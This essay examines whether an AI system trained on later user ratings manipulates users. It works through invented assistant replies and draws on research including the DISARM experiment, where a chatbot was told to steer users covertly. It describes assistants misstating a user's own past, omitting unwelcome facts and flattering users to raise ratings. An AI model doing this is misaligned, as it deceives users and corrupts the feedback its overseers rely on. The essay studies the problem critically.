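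Patients' memories are usually older and patchier than these. *When does imagery rescripting become a double-edged sword?* (Aleksic, Reineck and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that imitated such memories. In it, 267 people watched a film scene of prisoners torturing an inmate, either clearly or with the picture blurred and parts of the dialogue masked. The next day, some followed an audio recording in which guards burst in and stopped the attack. Blurring made everyone's memory worse, but rescripting didn't add errors, even after the blurred film. People whose recording encouraged rich sensory detail gave more correct answers than those who had no rescripting (17.8 against 15.5 out of 39 after the blurred film). Ganslmeier, Ehring and Wolkenstein also found no impairment from rescripting in a 2023 experiment that Aleksic and colleagues cite.

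Houben and colleagues found an effect that should worry therapists when they gave people false details about a film during rescripting. When the experiment took one day, these people more often said that the false details had been in the film. The effect also appeared in the combined data, but not when the researchers spread the experiment over three days. Only the rescripting group received false details, so the misinformation alone may have caused the effect, without the imagery contributing.

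*Effects of Imagery-Based Interventions on Voluntary Memory*, a systematic review of 95 studies, also attributes more of the risk to suggestive procedures than to imagery alone. *Nuances in the memory undermining effects of EMDR and imagery rescripting*, by contrast, describes the findings on rescripting and false memories as inconsistent. On balance, rescripting looks safe for factual memory when nobody introduces false information. But the experiments described here used healthy volunteers and events a day or two old, since researchers can't usually check a patient's memory of a real trauma against a record.

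Arntz gives therapists three precautions against false memories. They should say clearly that the new version is fantasy, avoid suggesting details of the real event that the patient hasn't reported, and decline to say whether a disputed memory is true. In Message C, the assistant goes against all three by telling her, as fact, something about her past that she never said. It could have written, "Imagine for a moment that you had only wanted to learn. Would the course look any different?" This invites her to try the same standard without misstating what she wanted.

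### True statements that mislead

Message B is a different problem, because it may well be true. Setbacks often turn out to be what people needed, but they also often turn out to be plain losses. The assistant could have said either with equal truth, and nothing it knew about her course gave it a reason to choose one over the other.

Selective emphasis can mislead without saying anything false, because people assume that what they hear is relevant to them. An assessor can test for it by putting the missing facts back. A fuller message B would read: "Setbacks often turn out to be what people needed, and often they don't, and I have no idea which yours will be." That version would lose most of its comfort. A fuller message A might add that the assistant should have told her to check with the employer. That would give her reason to think worse of the advice, but the four modules would still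 count towards her exam.

Message A could fail this test if the exam board offered the same four modules for free and the assistant knew it. Everything in the message would still be true, but it would omit a fact that takes away most of the consolation. Reading the message alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a true statement misleads, because that depends on what else is true.

No message can include everything, and people leave things out for decent reasons. A mourner who praises a dead friend's generosity doesn't have to mention his debts. An omission counts against a message when the sender knew a missing fact, or could easily have found it, and the fact would change the conclusion the listener is likely to draw.

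Judged this way, message B is poor information, though it may be harmless as comfort. If she hears it much as she would hear "get well soon", she draws no conclusion about the course, so the message doesn't mislead her. But if it raises her rating above her informed one, as in the invented figures earlier, either she has drawn a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support or her better mood has affected her judgement of the advice.

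### Truthful living and fitting feelings

It is not obvious why accuracy should matter so much if a false version of the past makes someone happier. Philosophers have debated this when discussing drugs and brain interventions that might one day erase or alter memories. In *Does memory modification threaten our authenticity?*, Erler (2011) argues that editing memories can make a life inauthentic in two ways. People may live by an untrue picture of their past, or they may stop responding to past events as they have reason to.

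The point about responses applies to message B. If the assistant was careless with €1,800 of her money, some annoyance is fitting. A message that removes that annoyance may stop her from reacting as the facts give her reason to, even though it changes none of her beliefs about them. It is hard to make a rule of this, since no one thinks she should stay angry for a year. But if her anger disappears when she has learned nothing new, an assessor has reason to look more closely.

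In *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, Erler (2022) asks how much weight truthfulness should have. Erler understands truthful living mainly as "clear-eyedness", which means living by accurate beliefs about oneself and one's circumstances, including the important parts of one's past. Clear-eyedness helps people learn from their mistakes and get on with others. It may also be good in itself, though Erler grants that not everyone thinks so. Other goods can outweigh it, most clearly when a memory causes PTSD. Erler thinks erasing an ordinary embarrassing memory isn't necessarily wrong, but is often a worse choice than an alternative such as getting a friend or therapist to help one see the event differently. For Erler, reframing can therefore ease pain without giving up the truth, provided that it leaves the facts alone.

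Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, are more permissive. They would let people decide for themselves unless the change harms others or, in certain ways, the person who makes it, or unless that person has a duty to keep the memory. A witness to a crime might have such a duty until after the trial. Erler accepts much of this, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether a less truthful life is worse when the person living it prefers it.

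The permissive view doesn't justify an assistant sending message C, because Liao and Sandberg give the choice to the person whose memory it is. Someone can decide to forget a failed romance, but the woman who accepts message C believes she is remembering, so she hasn't decided anything about her past.

### Reconstructed memories and rival interpretations

Some critics of the truthfulness argument reply that memory is never a faithful record, so there is little truth to protect. Erler discusses a study that supports them, in which Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked people soon after the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986 how they had heard the news, and asked them again two and a half years later. The later accounts scored an average of 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy. Other studies have found memory to be more reliable, including one that found about 70% accuracy for memories of the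 September 11 attacks after three years.

Erler answers that a low average score doesn't make most memories false. People remember the gist of an experience better than the details, and the gist usually matters more for how they live. The woman may misremember which day she paid or exactly what the assistant wrote. The gist is that she bought the course for its certificate, and message C replaces it.

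The objection also implies that the developer has no reason to ask her to rate the advice, because a memory too unreliable to contradict message C would be too unreliable to support a rating. Conversations with an assistant usually leave a written log, so this part of her past is easier to check than most. If memory is easy to distort, the assistant has a reason to consult the log before telling her what she had wanted.

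A better objection is that several interpretations can fit the same facts. The woman could reasonably blame the assistant, the employer or herself. More evidence would narrow the choice. If every other employer in town accepts the certificate, hers begins to look fussy, and if none does, the advice looks worse. But often more than one interpretation will still fit all the available evidence.

A person can remember the facts correctly and still misinterpret them. Erler discusses an example from the philosopher Walter Glannon, in which a young scientist makes a serious error in a conference talk and can't answer the experts who point it out. In one version, the scientist remembers all this correctly but concludes that he lacks the ability, when he had only prepared badly, and he gives up research for a clerical job. A friend who told him the real reason would both cheer him up and make his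 view of himself more accurate. Checking his original account of the talk for false statements would not have revealed his misinterpretation, because the account was accurate.

When the evidence supports several interpretations equally well, an assessor can't call any of them inaccurate. An assistant trained on later ratings would tend to suggest the account that makes it look good, perhaps the one that blames the employer. It would be more honest to offer her the other accounts as well, or to say that the evidence supports them equally. The assistant has even more freedom in choosing a standard for judging the course, since no fact makes the certificate a better measure than the skills she gained.

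Accuracy is still enough to rule out message C, which misstates her original standard. It counts against message B if she takes the message as news about her own course, and it counts in favour of message A, at least if the assistant hasn't held back a fact like the free modules. But message A would still be true if the assistant sent it every time she mentioned a refund, until she gave up asking, and then showed her the rating form.

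## Second test: by what means was the judgement changed?

Most people would object to an assistant that wore the woman down by repeating message A, even though the message is true. Being tired of asking for a refund is not a reason to think better of the advice. The first test doesn't catch this because it covers only the content of the message. The second test is about how the assistant changed her judgement, and whether that counts as manipulation.

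Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Persuading people means giving them reasons and leaving the decision to them, while coercing them means making the consequences of refusal too bad to accept. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from the other two, and the disagreement matters a good deal for an assistant that has learned in training what raises ratings.

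### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the target isn't aware of this and couldn't easily become aware of it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) draw on this account to define AI manipulation as an AI system covertly steering a user towards an objective the user can't see.

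Message C fits the account well. The woman can read the whole message, but she doesn't see that it has replaced her standard with another, and it would stop working if she did. With message B, she can tell that the assistant is trying to console her, though she may not notice her better mood affecting her rating. Message A conceals nothing about the modules, since she can look up the exam board's rules, but she doesn't know that the assistant picked this fact because customers who hear it give higher ratings.

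Whether that makes message A manipulative depends on what has to be hidden. If a hidden motive is enough, a colleague who gives you sound advice to impress the boss also counts as manipulative, which seems too strict. If the way the influence works has to be hidden, message A is not manipulative under this account.

Manipulation that happens in plain view is also a problem for the account. When a father sighs "after all I've done for you", his daughter may know what he is doing and give in anyway. A defender could reply that guilt works best on people who don't look closely at why they are giving in. That may be right about guilt, but it doesn't explain the repeated message A, because the woman knows why she stopped asking. The defender would probably have to call that case pressure and say it is wrong for some other reason.

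### Falling short of ideals

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that a belief should fit the evidence, a desire should fit what the person has reason to want, and an emotion should fit the situation. Noggle compares all three to levers with ideal settings. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the manipulator believes is its ideal setting. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by making him jealous while knowing that Desdemona has been faithful.

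Barnhill (2014), in *What Is Manipulation?*, keeps the ideals but focuses on the state the person ends up in. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing people so that they fall short of the ideals, typically in ways that don't serve their own interests.

The two versions lead to different judgements if the assistant has misread the log and believes message C is true. For Noggle this is an honest mistake, since the assistant is moving the user's belief towards what it takes to be the facts. Under Barnhill's wording it still seems to be manipulation, because the user ends up with a false belief about her own past that may cost her a refund.

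The ideals account explains what is wrong with the repeated message A, which makes her give up on something she still has reason to want. It also explains why message B is hard to judge. The message may bring her feelings closer to what the situation calls for if it leaves her a little calmer, but it has moved them too far if she ends up grateful for the advice.

The weakness of this account is that somebody has to specify the ideal setting, and the assistant's developer is badly placed to do so. Its verdicts are clear for beliefs that she can check against a record, but much less clear for feelings.

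### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is always careless but only sometimes hidden. A manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works, without caring whether it shows the person any reasons. This resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter can ignore it.

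On this account, it doesn't matter whether the daughter sees through her father's sigh, because he would have sighed whether or not she had a good reason to visit him. It also doesn't matter that message A is true when the assistant sends it for the tenth time, because by then the assistant has no further reason to offer.

One objection is that the account counts too much as manipulation. A parent who hugs a crying child isn't trying to reveal reasons either, yet hardly anyone would call the hug manipulative. A defender could answer that the hug isn't meant to change the child's judgement of anything. The same defence might work for Message B if the woman were upset and nobody was about to ask her opinion of the advice, but it is weaker because she is about to receive a rating form.

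| Account | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative, unless a hidden motive is enough | Manipulative if her mood affects her rating without her noticing | Manipulative |
| Falling short of ideals | Not manipulative | Manipulative if it leaves her more favourable than the facts warrant | Manipulative, though Noggle would excuse an honest mistake |
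| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why the assistant chose it | Manipulative if the assistant would send it after any setback to raise ratings | Manipulative, unless it is an honest attempt to remind her of her reasons |

### True messages chosen because they raise ratings

Suppose the developer blocks every false or misleading message, so that the assistant learns to send message A. In the invented figures, the woman's later rating then matches her informed one.

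She has no grounds for complaint on the ideals account, but on the indifference account the assistant has manipulated her, because it would have sent her something else if that had served its aims better. Oddly, the indifference account implies that two assistants could send her the same true sentence at the same moment and only one would be manipulating her.

The result looks less odd over a longer period. Suppose the assistant also knows that the certificate will expire in a year unless she pays to renew it. She would want to know this, but telling her would lower her rating, so an assistant trained on ratings doesn't mention it. After months of such omissions, she has heard the good news about its advice and little of the bad. Her beliefs then no longer match the evidence, and the two accounts agree again.

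So the ideals account seems better for judging whether a particular message wronged her, and the indifference account better for judging whether to trust the assistant that sent it. An assessor can apply the indifference account by asking whether the assistant would still have sent the message if it had been just as informative but had lowered the rating.

The wording of a message rarely shows by what means it changed a judgement. When two of the researchers working with Smith and colleagues separately labelled 100 chatbot replies for manipulative tactics and hidden incentives, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task agreed with them even less, scoring 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers gave up on judging from the text and had the chatbot record its tactic and aim before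 each reply.

### Whether a trained system needs an intention

Training on ratings can produce message C even if the system intends nothing, much as natural selection produced orchids that look like female wasps. Male wasps try to mate with these orchids and carry off their pollen, so orchids that fooled wasps left more descendants.

Noggle makes intention part of manipulation, as do Susser and colleagues. Read strictly, their accounts imply that such an assistant manipulates no one. The developer wanted only satisfied customers, so it may not have manipulated anyone either. An assessor who relied only on these accounts would have to conclude that nobody manipulated the woman, even though her judgement changed just as a manipulator would have wished.

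One way out is to say that the assistant does have something like an intention. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, and it then learned to talk users out of their trips. Something with a goal would be expected to find another way to the same result. But the model mostly adjusted between rounds of training, so the change may reflect the training process more than what the model was aiming at in any one conversation. The chatbot built by Smith and colleagues is a clearer case because it wrote down a tactic and a hidden aim before replying. However, it was instructed to do this, and an assistant that has picked up a habit in training may have no such plan.

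It seems better to separate blame from protection. Whether the assistant or its developer deserves blame probably depends on what they intended or knew. The woman needs protection from message C either way, and to protect her it is enough to know why the assistant sends it. Klenk's account is the easiest to adapt to this purpose, because a training process can select a message for its effect without anyone intending to mislead. The developer also stops being innocent if it continues the same training after its staff have seen ratings rise along with false beliefs, because that is a kind of indifference.

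### Gaslighting and invitations to reconsider

Gaslighting is an attack on a person's confidence in their own judgement. The name comes from the play *Gas Light*, which was filmed in 1944. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2019) uses the story as a central example. Gregory secretly searches the attic for jewels that belong to his wife, Paula. When he lights the gas there, the lamps in the rest of the house go dim. Paula notices, and he tells her she is imagining it. He also moves things around the house, then accuses her of moving them. She can't remember doing so, which seems to confirm that her memory is failing.

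The target may be a person's perception, as with the lamps, or their memory, emotions or reasoning. An assistant could attack the woman's memory by telling her "you never mentioned an employer", her emotions with "you're overreacting to a small setback", or her reasoning with "you're too upset to think about this clearly". Anger is often how people notice that someone has treated them badly, so a person who learns to distrust their anger may stop complaining about real wrongs.

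Following the philosopher Kate Abramson, Spear holds that the gaslighter wants to destroy the other person's standing to disagree. Abramson points out that a gaslighter who says "That's crazy" is closing the discussion, not asking the victim to rethink a reaction or see another perspective. If the victim produces evidence, the gaslighter ignores it and widens the attack on her motives and abilities.

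Abramson and Spear differ over how gaslighting works. Abramson argues that the victim gives in because of a threat, which may be unspoken, such as the loss of the relationship. Spear replies that trust and evidence can be enough. Paula believes Gregory because she takes him to be a reliable judge, and he then manufactures evidence that she isn't one. Spear's version is more worrying for AI assistants. An assistant has little to threaten a customer with, but customers may well trust its account of what they said last month. If it misreports a conversation that only it can search, it has an advantage much like Gregory's.

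Message C on its own probably falls short of gaslighting, because it replaces one memory without undermining her general confidence in her memory. The assessment depends on how the assistant responds if she writes back, "No, I wanted the certificate." If it checks the log and apologises, it has made an error and corrected it. If it answers that people under stress often misremember what they wanted, it has shifted from disputing one fact to questioning her ability to remember. An assessor should therefore read the assistant's reply to any objection as well as the original message.

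An honest invitation to reconsider might remind her of two things she had actually said: "In March you asked for a certificate this employer would accept, and here is that message. You also said you'd like to understand your own accounts. Does that count for anything now?" This invitation concerns one judgement, gives her a message to check, and leaves her free to answer no.

Helpful reframing is harder to distinguish from manipulation when someone's judgement is unreliable. Severe depression can bias a person's memories, and a therapist may have to tell a patient so. A therapist who uses a thought record still directs the patient's doubt at a particular thought, and teaches the patient a method for testing the next one alone. A gaslighter, by contrast, aims to make the victim more dependent on them over time.

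### The disclosure test

If hidden influence is suspect, the assessor can test it by writing down what the assistant did, what effect it had and why the assistant chose it. The assessor then asks whether the effect would last if the user read this explanation.

For message A, the explanation might be, "I told you about the four modules because customers who hear about them rate my advice higher." She may find this distasteful, but the modules still count towards her exam. For message B, it would be, "I say this to most people who complain, because it cheers them up and they rate me higher." Hearing that would leave her little comfort. The explanation for message C would leave her none: "You told me you wanted the certificate. I said otherwise because people who believe it rate me higher."

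Honest influence can fail the test. A coach's pep talk might not work if the coach first explained its purpose. Li and colleagues found that people thought less of the same reappraisal once they knew it came from an AI. Dishonest influence can also pass, because some effects persist after the influence is explained. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias still gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

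It therefore helps to ask both whether the effect would survive her reading the explanation, which an experiment can measure, and whether she would still have a reason to hold her new judgement. A lingering good mood from message B might make the effect last, but it wouldn't give her a reason for the judgement.

### The DISARM experiment

Smith and colleagues ran an experiment close to the disclosure test. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 488 of them. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how sure they were. They then chose one of the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest and asked a chatbot about it.

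The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Its instructions were to steer each participant towards a harmful view of the topic without revealing that it had an agenda. It could use at most one of 17 manipulative tactics in each reply, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and it had to back off when someone resisted. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages.

Of the participants, 250 used the chatbot with nothing added, and the other 238 used it through an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, the interface showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged every reply that used a tactic. Participants who clicked on a tagged reply could see the suspicious phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve.

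On average, people without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view, while people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Both groups' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points, so the warnings seem to have protected people without making them doubt their own judgement.

Everyone then rated the advice. The researchers revealed that they had told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, explained the chatbot's goal, and asked for the same ratings again.

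| Average rating of the advice (1 to 7) | No warnings, before the reveal | No warnings, after | With warnings, before the reveal | With warnings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Would act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

In the group without warnings, accuracy ratings fell by about a point after the reveal and bias ratings rose by about a point. These participants' good opinion of the advice therefore depended partly on not knowing its purpose. They kept much of that opinion even after learning that the chatbot was trying to harm them, still rating its advice 4.09 for helpfulness, slightly above the middle of the scale. People who had seen warnings during the conversation gave the advice lower final ratings on every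 measure of quality. If the same holds for real assistants, a warning during the conversation would do more good than one on the rating form.

The drop in ratings after the reveal is hard to interpret on its own. No one in the study talked to an honest chatbot, so we can't tell how far ratings of good advice would fall after a similar announcement. Some participants may also have rated the advice lower because they thought the researchers expected it. Participants did not rate the original statement again after the reveal, so the study can't show whether the 15-point change in belief lasted.

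People who were shown the warnings rarely challenged the chatbot's motives, doing so in only 4.6% of their messages. They argued with the content in 28.4% and offered no resistance in 40.5%. A developer can't count on users to apply the disclosure test, even when the interface displays warnings.

### What the developers' own rules require

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The constitution also includes a form of the disclosure test, which holds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't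 be comfortable disclosing.

One example in the constitution is close to reframing. Someone whose pet died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't simply claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared. Claude chooses what to emphasise out of compassion, and it says nothing false.

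The example passes the disclosure test fairly easily. The AI could say "I mentioned hindsight because I didn't want you to judge yourself more harshly than you deserve" without weakening its point about hindsight. That point would not hold if a vet had warned the owner weeks earlier, because the owner would have had the clarity at the time.

OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one value, honesty and transparency, covers what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and another, facilitating human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

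The Spec's explicit ban on manipulation is in its "red-line principles", where OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these principles unchanged in the new version. They mainly cover what people may do with the models, so they do not apply well to an assistant that learned message C in training.

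A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec fits better. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. It may point out, for example, that a user could regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what users will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Message C breaks that rule by presenting a standard that she might come to adopt as the one she started with.

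Both companies' rules therefore allow message A and exclude message C. Anthropic's rules are more specific about means, and would probably also exclude message B if it comforted her only because she mistook a general statement for news about her course. OpenAI's rules apply to message B only through the broader values of honesty and agency. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases, and the angry email is one of the easier examples.

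Rules about replies also don't specify what the training rewards. OpenAI comes closest to addressing this in "No other objectives", a section added in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI describes the section as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A developer could sincerely keep that promise and still train on later ratings, believing that they measure benefit. The warning about immediate approval doesn't rule this out either, because a later rating isn't immediate. Written rules are also only aims, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the Spec that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

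The bookkeeping case also has a difficulty that the pet example lacks. Claude had nothing to do with the pet's death, so its kindness doesn't disadvantage the owner or excuse Claude. When an assistant consoles someone about its own bad advice, the same sentence can be both compassionate and self-serving. "You couldn't have known the employer would refuse" may be true and kind, but it also distracts from the fact that the assistant could have told her to ask. The pet's owner had also raised the question of blame and wanted help with it, whereas the woman had asked about a refund.

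## Third test: did the person agree to it?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Ontario tried to give patients a better memory of a colonoscopy, a painful examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003, *Memories of colonoscopy*). For about half of the 682 patients, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was less painful than what had come before. The patients had given written consent, but nobody told them which group they were in or whether the doctor had done anything extra.

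### The peak-end pattern

Looking back on a painful episode, people tend to judge it by its worst and last moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the peak-end pattern. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) demonstrated it with cold water in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which most still found painful, though less so. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, although it added half a minute of pain.

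Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found something similar in patients undergoing painful medical procedures. The pain they remembered depended strongly on the worst moment and the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

The colonoscopy trial applied the pattern. Staff opened a sealed envelope with each patient's assignment only after the tube was fully inserted, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then. During the examination, patients moved a marker on a screen once a minute to show how much it hurt. After the sedatives wore off, they marked their total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line. The researchers then searched billing records to see who had another colonoscopy over a typical follow-up of about five years.

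| | Usual ending | Longer, milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked colonoscopy the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Remembered discomfort fell by about a tenth. The effect on returning is less certain, because 53% of patients returned with the milder ending and 48% without it, a difference that could easily be chance in a trial of this size. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what it found. The odds of returning were then 1.41 times as high with the milder ending (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.96). Most of the effect came from the patients who were least likely to return, 43% of whom came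 back with the milder ending and 32% without it.

Remembered discomfort also fit the peak-end pattern only loosely. It correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). It barely correlated with the length of the examination (0.10), which is why three extra minutes did not make the memory worse.

### What the patients had agreed to

The patients had agreed to have a colonoscopy and to take part in a study. Redelmeier and colleagues don't say what the consent form disclosed, but they do say that the hospital's ethics committee approved the use of the minute-by-minute ratings "to deflect attention", so some patients may have thought the study was only about measuring pain. The researchers also asked staff to stay in position and behave as before, so that patients wouldn't notice that the examination was effectively over.

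Whether the colonoscopy patients agreed depends on whether the consent form told them that researchers were trying to change patients' memories. If it did, they agreed to most of what happened, even though they didn't know which group they were in. People in a blinded drug trial similarly agree that they may get the drug or a dummy pill and that nobody will tell them which. But if the form described only a study of pain, the patients didn't agree to this influence, however carefully they read it.

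The medical benefit is a strong reason to offer patients the milder ending, but it doesn't show that any of them agreed to it. Colonoscopy can prevent deaths from bowel cancer, and a patient who stays away because of a bad memory may die of something treatable. The benefit also varied from patient to patient. Redelmeier and colleagues point out that a repeat colonoscopy isn't always necessary and that they didn't know what each patient's doctor had advised, so some of the extra examinations may have done little good.

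Given the benefit, most patients would probably have agreed if someone had asked. Some might still have refused because they wanted the tube out as soon as possible, or wanted an accurate memory of the pain when deciding how much sedation to ask for next time. Guessing that people would agree is a poor substitute for asking when there is time, and someone could have asked these patients when they went over the consent form.

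Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge the tension with patients' autonomy. They suggest that doctors might take special care to be gentle at the end of an unpleasant procedure. Most of that needs no separate consent, because withdrawing the tube gently spares the patient pain. But the extra minutes only added a little mild discomfort to improve the patient's memory of the procedure, and a patient could reasonably want a say in that.

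### Four things a person can agree to

Whether the person agreed depends on what they were asked to agree to. In the colonoscopy case, a doctor could have made four separate requests of the patient.

- Consent to a service: "Will you have a colonoscopy?"
- Consent to a kind of influence: "May we try to change how you remember it?"
- Consent to a particular reframing, or in this case a particular change to the memory: "May we leave the tube in for up to three more minutes, so that you remember less pain?"
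- Consent to the influencer's interest in the result: "We hope this will bring you back, and we earn a fee if it does. Do you still agree?"

The last request is realistic. Doctors in Ontario billed the health ministry for each colonoscopy, so a clinic that routinely used the milder ending would earn money by improving patients' memories of the procedure. Its medical reasons could still be sincere, but a patient might weigh them differently after hearing about the fee.

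Agreeing to one thing doesn't imply agreeing to another. A patient may want a colonoscopy without wanting anyone to adjust their memory of it. A client may welcome a new interpretation from a therapist but resent the same words from a salesman whose bonus depends on her rating.

More detailed consent isn't always better, though. Nobody can approve every sentence of a conversation in advance, and someone who trusts a coach may be happy to agree to the general approach and leave the rest to the coach. This general consent covers what the person could reasonably have expected. Someone who says "help me see this differently" has agreed to some awkward questions and unwelcome comparisons, but not to the coach misreporting what she said in March.

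### Consent in psychotherapy

A therapist can't get all the necessary consent from a client on the first day, because neither of them knows yet what the client will reinterpret. Suppose the woman with the useless certificate sees a therapist about her shame over the €1,800. At the first session, the therapist explains what the sessions cost, what other kinds of help are available, and that they will test some of her thoughts against the evidence. If she agrees, she has consented to a service and a kind of influence.

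Three weeks later, the therapist and client find that her shame has less to do with the course than with her father, who always called her careless. She came to talk about money, and her first agreement doesn't obviously cover a new view of her childhood. So the therapist should ask whether she wants to discuss it, and accept her answer if she says no.

This is why good therapists renew informed consent during treatment. Some methods have this partly built in. With a thought record, the patient writes the balanced thought herself and can refuse to write one she doesn't believe. Imagery rescripting calls for a more explicit request, because the patient needs to know beforehand that the therapist is asking her to imagine something that never happened.

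The therapist's own interest is usually easy to see. A therapist who charges by the session earns more from longer treatment, and a client who pays the bills can consider that when the therapist recommends ten more sessions. The client would know less about the therapist's interest if the clinic secretly based its therapists' pay on clients' satisfaction scores.

Renewed consent has its own weakness, because six months of therapy have changed the person giving it. A manipulative therapist could in principle produce a client who agrees to anything. Bob, the imaginary user whose AI system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, would gladly have consented to more conspiracy theories by the second step. Consent at the start avoids this problem, but it can't cover what nobody foresaw. Therapists can reduce the difficulty by writing down the client's goals at the start and returning to them, and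 by making it easy for the client to stop or ask for another opinion. Approval given only after the change is even harder to interpret and needs its own test.

Consent also means less when it is hard to refuse. A court may have ordered the treatment, or the client may depend on the therapist so much that saying no feels like a betrayal.

### A user who never asked for coaching

In the original case, the woman has no therapist and has only asked an AI assistant about a refund. When she opened her account, she presumably accepted terms of service, which may have mentioned that the company uses feedback to improve its products. By accepting them she consented to a service, but few customers would take that as permission for the assistant to change what they think of the advice before they rate it.

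She invites some influence by asking her question. People who ask about a refund generally want to hear relevant facts, so message A, about the four modules, falls within what she asked for as long as the assistant also answers the question. Message B is borderline. She has more or less asked for a kind word about setbacks if she has told the assistant how upset she is, but not if she only wrote "How do I get my money back?"

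Nothing she wrote could count as agreeing to message C, which misstates what she wanted from the course. People sometimes consent to being deceived when they know a deception is coming, as when they buy a ticket to a magic show, but she doesn't know that she is being deceived.

It seems fair to expect more explicit consent the more the influencer stands to gain and the harder the influence is to notice. Friends tell each other to look on the bright side without asking permission, and conversation would be unbearable if every consoling remark needed prior approval. But a friend isn't rated afterward, and the woman can usually tell what a friend is trying to do. By this standard, an assistant whose training depends on her rating should ask for more explicit consent than a friend would, at least in the conversation just before the rating form.

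The assistant could write: "I can explain how to claim a refund. If you like, we could also look at whether the course is still useful to you. The company will ask you to rate my advice later, and it uses the ratings to train me." If she accepts the offer, she has agreed to this kind of influence, knowing that the assistant has an interest in how she rates it. If she ignores the offer and asks about the refund again, the assistant should take that as a no.

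Such requests can become a formality. People who click "accept" on every website will probably do the same here, and a yes given out of habit is weak evidence of agreement. Also, if customers who accept the offer give higher ratings, training on those ratings will favour the wording that gets the most acceptances, even if it isn't the clearest. An assessor should therefore check how easy it is to decline and what the assistant does when someone declines.

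### The objection that disclosure spoils the effect

Some harmless influences, like the coach's pep talk, may stop working once someone explains them. A patient who knows why the tube is still there, for example, may feel irritated instead of relieved. If so, requiring consent would deprive people of a benefit many of them would want.

The colonoscopy trial can't show whether this is true of the milder ending, because it had no group of patients who knew about it. Participants in the cold-water experiment had felt both endings and still preferred the longer trial, so the peak-end pattern may not depend much on secrecy. But feeling an extra 30 seconds of cold is different from being told why they were added.

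Researchers also have reason to keep quiet because patients who know what a study is meant to show may report less pain to be helpful, which would invalidate the results. This justifies some secrecy in an experiment that patients have agreed to join, but not in a hospital that uses the method routinely or a company whose assistant is talking to customers.

Even where secrecy helps, it seldom has to be complete. A doctor could say beforehand, "We sometimes finish slowly, because people then remember the examination as less painful. We won't mention it at the time. Is that all right?" The patient would know about the influence and its purpose, but wouldn't know on the day whether the last few minutes were part of it. An assistant could offer a setting for a more encouraging view of setbacks, which users turn on once and can turn off at any time. Such advance consent could excuse an influence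 that fails the disclosure test, because the person has accepted that the effect may depend on not thinking about it.

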